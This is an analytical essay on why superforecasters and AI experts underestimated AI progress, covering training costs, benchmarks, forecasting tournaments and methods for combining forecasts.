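The teams had several arguments for low spending, which Hadshar quotes:

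- Training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years.
- Technology companies were cutting costs, and "the days of 'easy money' may be over".
- Developers were running short of text to train on, so one team expected that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", a DeepMind model from 2022.
- Cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the cost of each experiment.
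- Developers might build AI from many separately trained parts, so that single experiments stayed small even as total spending rose.

One team also calculated that if spending kept growing as fast as it had in earlier years, a single experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, beyond the budget of even the largest companies. This was a good reason to expect slower growth. In 2018 OpenAI had estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and later analysis put the doubling time at about six months, or fourfold growth a year. But the end of tenfold growth doesn't imply growth of 9%, because growth could slow enormously and spending could still double every year.

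It seems to have done roughly that. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. That is almost five times the median forecast for 2030 and nearly double the 95th percentile of $250 million. It also exceeds the superforecasters' median for 2050, which works out at about $300 million. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run, after inflation, has doubled every year since GPT-4 in 2023, rising about tenfold in total.

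Other estimates are higher. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts it at 3.5 times. The figures cover different periods and sets of models, and developers rarely publish their costs. But by every estimate, spending grew faster than the top of Epoch's range, so the forecast from the group that relied on past trends was also too low.

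Commenting on Hadshar's post, Kokotajlo was baffled that the forecasters could be so far off. Another commenter called the forecasts low but "not ridiculous", since they were made before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and before anyone had published much about GPT-4. Kokotajlo answered that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing. That was public knowledge, and it makes a $35 million experiment in 2024 look like a strange best guess. Forecasters who started from company budgets would have avoided much of the error.

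### Old data on chips and algorithms

On other inputs, the superforecasters more often erred because their information was out of date. One question was about training efficiency, measured by how much less computing developers would need to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a 2012 system. The latest figure available to the teams was a 44-fold improvement by May 2019, or a doubling about every 16 months. The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 and 2030 nearly continued that trend, implying a doubling every 19 months. But an analysis published in December 2022, after the tournament closed, found that efficiency was doubling every nine months.

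One team argued from precedent that a 44-fold improvement is "often very hard to sustain" and that such rates usually fall back, but this argument had only a small effect on the forecast. Most of the gap came from extending an older, slower trend.

Some forecasters made a simpler mistake about chip prices. According to Hadshar, they took their base rates from outdated figures and, without realising it, predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Because they started from the wrong price, their forecasts would have been wrong whatever they assumed about the pace of change.

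### Three different errors

"Status quo bias" can describe several mistakes that call for different remedies. A forecaster may assume that a growing quantity will barely change, expect growth to continue but extend the wrong trend, or extend the best available trend just before it breaks.

The spending forecasts come closest to assuming no change, but the forecasters saw what looked like several years of flat spending in the few published costs. The same post on the Direct Approach model cites a 2023 estimate that training costs had roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022. Given that longer record, the flat stretch was either a pause or an accident of which models had published costs.

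The time-horizon forecasts went wrong by extending a long-run trend that was too slow, whereas the spending forecasts went wrong by relying on the recent past. A rule such as "trust the last two years" would have helped on time horizons and hurt on spending. A forecaster has to explain why growth sped up or paused, and judge whether the cause is likely to last.

Google's Minerva result on MATH was a break in trend, and so was the arrival in September 2024 of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models of the older kind. Someone who extended the older rate over the next two years would have expected a gain of 12 points and seen 28. Extrapolating a trend can't predict such a break, and starting from base rates can't either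 unless the forecaster has a record of how often breaks occur.

A break in a trend is also hard to recognise after it happens. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the slower trend and the faster one. Halfway between 6 and 14 points a year is 10, which is a sensible hedge but still too low if the faster rate continues. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons was slightly above the long-run trend, but within two months she thought it was much too low, according to Planned Obsolescence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a similar account of an AI safety researcher who was surprised by two successive sets of new models. Cotra and this researcher both follow AI professionally, so their low expectations can't come from forecasting it the way they would forecast an election.

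### How much the habit explains

The habit is consistent with much of the record. Superforecasters underestimated quantities that multiplied, their errors were larger on longer-range forecasts, and some teams said they started from current costs and adjusted them modestly. Other facts fit this explanation less well.

Experts made much the same errors. The two groups' ranges for spending growth overlap, and their forecasts of time horizons for the end of 2026 were almost identical. If anchoring on the present is responsible, it is a common human tendency rather than a by-product of superforecasters' training. Stronger anchoring among superforecasters could still explain why they gave lower forecasts on AI than experts did in the XPT, but they expected the eight-hour time horizon sooner than experts did.

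In the XPT overall, mechanical forecasts of no change and of a continuing trend both scored better than individual participants. Assuming more change on every question would have made participants' scores worse. Superforecasters expected too much progress on carbon capture and hydrogen, for example. They seem to have had trouble judging when to depart from the status quo, expecting too much change on some questions and too little on others.

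Some exponential forecasts about AI have failed. In a 2020 model of AI progress, Cotra predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion by 2025. GPT-3, the largest published model of 2020, cost about $4.6 million, although secret projects may have cost more. If Grok 4 was the most expensive run of 2025, Cotra's forecast for that year was about twice the true figure, while the superforecasters' forecast, extended from 2024 at 19% a year, was about $42 million, a twelfth of the true figure. Cotra was much closer, but she still misjudged when spending would reach each level.

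Growth in chip supply has slowed too. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has since grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted nearly six times the actual figure.

We can also ask how much of the superforecasters' doubt about AI came from expecting slow growth in its inputs. Epoch's Direct Approach model estimates when developers will have enough computing power for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that makes world output grow by more than 15% in a year. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives three probabilities that this will happen by 2070:

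| Basis of the estimate | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Model with Epoch's own inputs | 76% |
| Model with superforecasters' spending and algorithm forecasts | 53% |
| Superforecasters' direct answer | 3.75% |

On the log-odds scale, the slower inputs account for slightly less than a quarter of the gap between 76% and the superforecasters' 3.75% for transformative AI. The rest comes from doubts about the model or about whether powerful AI would make the economy grow so fast. The superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence a 13% chance by 2070, more than three times their figure for transformative AI. So their errors on spending and benchmarks can explain only a small part of their doubt about a transformed economy, and they might have given a low probability even if they had forecast every input correctly.

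Superforecasters' answers about distant dates also changed with the wording. About 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Two extra years can't justify that difference. Experts were no more consistent, with 36% and 61% on the same two questions. Because the answers varied this much, we can't be sure which past cases people had in mind.

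### Which past cases resemble AI?

To use a base rate, forecasters must choose a reference class. The two sides in FRI's adversarial collaboration chose different ones when they estimated the risk of catastrophe. For AI progress over the next few years, the main options are technology in general and AI's own recent record.

People who prefer the broader class can argue that every fast trend eventually runs short of something, such as money, electricity, data or time, and that those who extend the trend rarely know where the limit is. Some limits are visible in advance. Epoch AI reports that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months probably make no economic sense. At that pace, developers will reach the limit around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation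 since 2018, so growth could then slow unless developers compensate with more chips. World output, meanwhile, has never grown by 15% in a year, despite electricity, computers and the internet. A forecaster who gives that record a lot of weight follows the method that worked in geopolitics, and so far AI has had no large effect on GDP that would prove the method wrong.

People who prefer AI's own record can reply that the last several years of AI progress are the best guide to the next year. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while forecasters kept finding reasons to expect a slowdown. *AI 2027*'s *Timelines Forecast* (2025) includes a method that extends METR's trend until AI can do any programming task that the best engineers at a leading AI company can do. On this view, a steady growth rate is the forecast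 of no change, so anyone who predicts a slowdown should have to say what new development will cause it and when.

One side therefore assumes that the state of the world will stay the same, while the other assumes that AI will keep improving at the same rate. When a quantity has been measured for years, as time horizons and training costs have, its own growth rate is the better guide to the next year or two. The resolved AI forecasts support this, since many of the largest misses came from expecting less growth than the record already showed. There is no such series to extend for GDP or human extinction. The effect of a trend in software tasks on either one depends on many decisions by companies, governments and ordinary people, and forecasters disagree about what those decisions will be.

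Over longer periods, even a well-measured trend needs to be checked against other evidence. If the cost of the most expensive training run keeps doubling each year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will reach about $16 billion in 2030. If it grows 3.5-fold each year instead, it will be more than $250 billion. Both rates come from recent estimates of the same trend, and a forecaster could find reason to doubt the higher figure more only by considering how much companies could raise and spend.

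## What knowledge of the field adds

A forecaster needs to know what is driving a trend in AI to judge whether it will last, and people who work on AI should know more about that than generalists do. The evidence that superforecasters beat experts on the experts' own subjects is weaker than its reputation suggests, though that claim helped make them famous. But research expertise alone hasn't produced good AI forecasts. The best short-range forecasts have come from people who both follow AI closely and practise forecasting.

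### Why knowledge might matter more for AI

Most educated people pick up a working understanding of elections and wars from years of reading the news, but few had a comparable understanding of language models in 2022. According to AI Impacts, even in geopolitics the best forecasters knew more about their subject than other forecasters did. A superforecaster answering questions about AI may lack that advantage.

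Some of the useful knowledge is about how a benchmark works. The highest possible score on RE-Bench is about 1.82, according to Epoch AI, but some respondents to the AI 2025 survey forecast higher scores. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, cautious respondents argued that AI would need visual skills that language models lacked, but AI can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. Most respondents had some experience in AI, so people with a general background in the field evidently don't always know such details.

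People inside AI companies also see results first, and an unpublished benchmark score can be the answer to a forecasting question. Secret information may help less in geopolitics, where an intercepted message is usually only a clue to what a government will do. Christian Ruhl, commenting on *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, also cites research showing that people give information more weight when they know it is secret, which can make their forecasts worse.

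On the Millennium Prize question, knowing how fast AI was improving at mathematics helped more than knowing how hard the problems were. Murphy and colleagues quote a LEAP panelist who cited their own expertise as a mathematician and wrote that current AI seemed unable to do "creative mathematical work at all". Another panelist cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that his company would solve one of the problems within 12 to 18 months. The first apparent solution came about two months after that period ended, and the Riemann proof came from Anthropic, not DeepMind, but Hassabis was still much closer than most forecasters.

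### Why experts can forecast badly

Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, the usual evidence that expertise adds little to forecasting, mainly compared two groups of people with doctorates. One group forecast in its own area and the other, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes", forecast outside it. Gavin Leech, who wrote *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* with Misha Yagudin, found this when he went back to the book, which many people remember as showing that well-read generalists did as well as experts. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts. So the study suggests that specialising further adds little for people who already know a lot, but not that knowledge is useless. By analogy, an economist who reads AI papers might forecast AI as well as a machine-learning researcher, while someone who only reads headlines might not.

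Tetlock also found that experts who explained events through one big theory were less accurate than those who drew on several. Some LEAP panelists may have made this mistake on the Millennium question. Several argued that AI would need "entirely new architectures", and one predicted that researchers' commitment to language models would delay the search for alternatives. But specialists who strongly believed that existing methods would keep improving have done well so far. Forecasts based on a single theory tend to be right or wrong together, so a few years of good results can't show whether a forecaster has unusual insight or just picked the right theory.

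Another problem is that experts on AI risk may have entered the field because they were already worried. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion of the XPT, one commenter points out that selection can also affect the forecasters. Those who come to think the risk is substantial may leave general forecasting to work on AI safety, which would lower the typical estimate among those who remain. Another commenter argues that safety researchers' jobs depend on the risk being high. Someone replied that AI developers have the opposite incentive, and that the same accusation could be made against experts on nuclear war or climate change. These arguments can explain why the groups differ, but they don't show which group is right. They also matter less for benchmark forecasts, which anyone can check.

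### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

During the geopolitical tournament, US intelligence analysts forecast many of the same events in a prediction market on a classified network. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the analysts, a leaked figure. People usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues for the claim. It found that the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23 on a version of the Brier score, a difference of about 35%.

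*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* gives several reasons why this doesn't show that superforecasters know better than analysts:

- **The two sides combined their forecasts differently.** The project gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result toward 0 or 1. The analysts' forecast was the price in a market with few traders. When the project's own volunteers traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.
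- **The winning forecasts weren't from superforecasters alone.** They came from a pool of mostly ordinary volunteers. Good Judgment later confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.
- **Some analysts may have answered outside their specialty.** Ruhl gives the example of an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts chose their own questions, so they may have kept to what they knew, or they may have treated the market as a break from their usual work.
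- **The researchers picked the winning method afterwards.** They had compared about twenty. This probably matters little, because several of the project's other methods were almost as accurate.

Some of these points could also mean that the study understated the superforecasters' lead. A pool of superforecasters alone might have done better than the mixed one. The analysts who took part may also have been better forecasters than their colleagues. *Too soon to tell* (2019), a commentary on a related study, notes that these analysts were a small, self-selected part of the intelligence community and that the market gave them clear feedback on their accuracy. Superforecasters may still have had a real advantage, but its size can't be measured from this study because nobody pooled the analysts' forecasts in the same way.

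Leech and Yagudin found few other studies that compared the two groups. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. An unpublished extension of another, the only study they found that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. The rest had too few experts, or experts with aims other than accuracy. The review took only about two person-weeks, so it may have missed some studies, but it is a reason to be careful with general claims. For example, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, says that experts are often poor forecasters in their own area and that superforecasting skill doesn't necessarily transfer. Either claim may be true, but there is little direct evidence for them.

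In March 2022, a few months before Minerva's result on MATH, Leech and Yagudin gave a 40% chance that subject knowledge significantly improves forecasts in fields like machine learning, and that it might be better to recruit machine-learning professionals keen on forecasting.

### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran a large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, less than two years after the survey, rather than the roughly 29 years they had expected.

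Other groups were also wrong, but by less. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. Its question is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a mathematics journal must publish the proof after peer review. In the summer of 2025, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between those figures reaches 50% in about 2037.

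The LEAP experts' question was looser because it allowed substantial help from AI, though it also had the stricter requirement that the Clay Institute report the solution. The experts also answered after several more months of progress. These differences mean that the gap of about 17 years between the researchers and the LEAP experts can't measure the value of forecasting practice. Some of the gap may still come from the surveys' methods. LEAP gives people background data and pays them for accuracy, which Murphy and colleagues say earlier surveys of AI researchers did not do.

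Researchers' forecasts have also changed quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by a date 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey. A shift that large suggests that years of research had given them little basis for choosing a date, even though forecasts should change after surprising news and 2023 brought plenty.

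This isn't very surprising, because AI research and AI forecasting are different jobs. A researcher may spend years on one problem in computer vision without plotting how fast language models are improving at mathematics. People can easily mistake the researcher's understanding of why current methods fail for knowledge of how long they will keep failing.

### Computer scientists, economists and company staff

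In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the AI forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and the small differences they did find were rarely statistically significant. This suggests that technical knowledge alone is not enough to improve AI forecasts. The experts were well qualified. Ten of the 76 computer scientists were among the 200 most cited authors in AI, and 20 of the 76 people from industry worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

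The groups from the four fields gave similar forecasts, so none can have been much more accurate than the others on the questions that have resolved. One explanation is that technical knowledge adds little. Another is that FRI gave everyone the same recent data with each question, so the economists had much of what a computer scientist would already have known. If the second explanation is right, generalists could make up for much of their missing expertise by spending an hour with the right data.

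LEAP may also have missed many of the people with the most useful knowledge. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people FRI invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' answers more weight to compensate, and the results hardly changed. This correction works if the staff who answered think like those who didn't, but people who know about unreleased models may be especially likely to decline.

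General forecasting skill doesn't seem to push AI forecasts strongly in one direction either. FRI had earlier scored 832 members of the public on 24 short-range questions on subjects such as the weather and share prices. The more accurate half expected less AI progress than the other half in 28% of forecasts and more in 22%, with no statistically significant difference in the remaining 50%. So superforecasters' lower forecasts in the XPT probably don't come from general accuracy alone. Their training, age or approach to unfamiliar subjects could all be part of the reason.

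### Four kinds of forecaster

The table compares superforecasters, AI researchers, people with both AI knowledge and forecasting practice, and the leaders of AI companies. An asterisk marks entries based on little evidence.

| Group | Benchmarks up to a year ahead | Longer-range milestones | AI companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Too low: about 10 points on FrontierMath | Too late: 10 years on Olympiad gold | Too low: year-end forecast passed by July* |
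| AI researchers and other experts | Too low: about 10 points on FrontierMath | Too late: 5 years on Olympiad gold,* about 28 on a famous open problem | No forecast to compare |
| AI knowledge and forecasting practice | Mixed: from 20 points too low to 7 too high | Too late: milestones came 30% to 50% faster than Cotra predicted* | Too low: by about half |
| Company leaders | No forecast to compare | Too early: up to a year late on six-month predictions* | No forecast to compare |

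The superforecasters' revenue figure comes from one question whose deadline hasn't passed. The Olympiad figure for experts comes from the XPT, where few AI specialists answered some of the questions and everyone had months of discussion, so it is weak evidence about researchers without forecasting practice. Cotra's figure is one person's assessment of their own forecasts. The figure for company leaders is Todd's reading of public statements, and bold statements that came true are easier to remember than those that didn't. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, but a single success picked out afterwards doesn't show that executives forecast well in general.

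The benchmark and revenue cells for people with both kinds of experience come from the AI 2025 survey, but few of its respondents had a known forecasting record. We can learn more from the five serious AI forecasters whose ranks are public: Cotra, Peter Wildeford and three staff of the AI Futures Project. All five finished in the top tenth of more than 400 respondents, most of whom also followed AI. People publicise good results more readily than bad ones, so the true pattern may be weaker. Still, this is the best evidence that forecasting practice adds something beyond knowledge of AI.

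People who know the field make mistakes too. In May 2025 Epoch AI's reviewer expected the FrontierMath record to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, but it was 40.7%, even though Epoch had created the benchmark. The reviewer had relied partly on the division of problems into undergraduate, graduate and research levels, which turned out to be a poor guide to which ones AI could solve. Even the AI 2027 scenario underestimated 2026 revenue. Todd notes that it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

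*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Steinhardt's contests, that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. But the researchers' forecasts were essentially Steinhardt's own, made with an hour's help from his group, and the people it calls superforecasters were Hypermind's mixed crowd. The paper's recommendation is sounder. It proposes frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with separate accuracy records for each type of forecaster.

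### Which forecasts to use, and how to combine them

For benchmark scores over the next year or two, it makes sense to give the most weight to people who follow AI and have a forecasting record. If no such forecast is available, experts deserve somewhat more weight than superforecasters, given the XPT results. An academic title by itself is a poor reason to trust a date for an AI milestone. Company leaders' statements may contain hints about unreleased results, but the leaders have money at stake, so their dates are best read as the early end of a range.

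Superforecasters deserve more weight when the outcome depends on governments, voters or the habits of ordinary people. They predicted novices' performance in a laboratory better than virologists did, and the specialists in the AI 2025 survey expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was. On revenue questions, no group deserves extra weight.

Many questions involve both kinds of judgment, and it can help to split them. Suppose the question is whether a US state will let AI prescribe medicines without a doctor by 2029, and that this can happen only if AI is good enough. AI specialists might give a 70% chance that it will be. Superforecasters, told to assume that it is, might give a 10% chance that a state will allow it. Multiplying these gives 7%. If the superforecasters had answered the whole question alone and given AI only a 30% chance of being good enough,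 they would have said 3%. The same approach suits forecasts of an AI catastrophe, which depends on whether anyone builds a dangerous system and how people respond to it. But no group has a record of forecasting that response, so Karger's suggestion of checking whether the decision depends on which group is right is still worth following.

A simple way to combine two groups' forecasts on the same question is to average their log-odds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave the four AI results in the XPT an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. Weighting the groups equally gives 15.8%, and giving the experts three times as much weight gives 19.8%. Both are below the experts' own figure, so changing the weights can't correct the forecast when both groups underestimate progress.

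The Good Judgment Project's practice of pushing pooled forecasts toward 0 or 1 would have increased the error. Doubling the log-odds of the 15.8% forecast, for example, turns it into 3.4%. This adjustment helps when forecasters each hold different evidence and are individually too cautious, but it reduces accuracy when they share the same mistaken assumption, as they seem to have done on AI.

A better remedy is to average in a trend forecast as though it came from another group. For METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, the superforecasters and experts expected about 3.5 hours, and the geometric mean of three trends was 6.2 hours. The geometric mean of those two figures is about 4.7 hours. Someone who knows the field can then argue for a higher or lower forecast, for instance because a company has announced a new model or because METR lacks tasks long enough to test it.

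Past accuracy on similar questions is a better basis for weighting forecasters than membership of any group. Among the LEAP experts, individuals differed much more than fields did, so choosing the right experts matters more than choosing the right profession. Ruhl thinks forecasting platforms are promising largely because they can identify real experts more reliably than a doctorate does.
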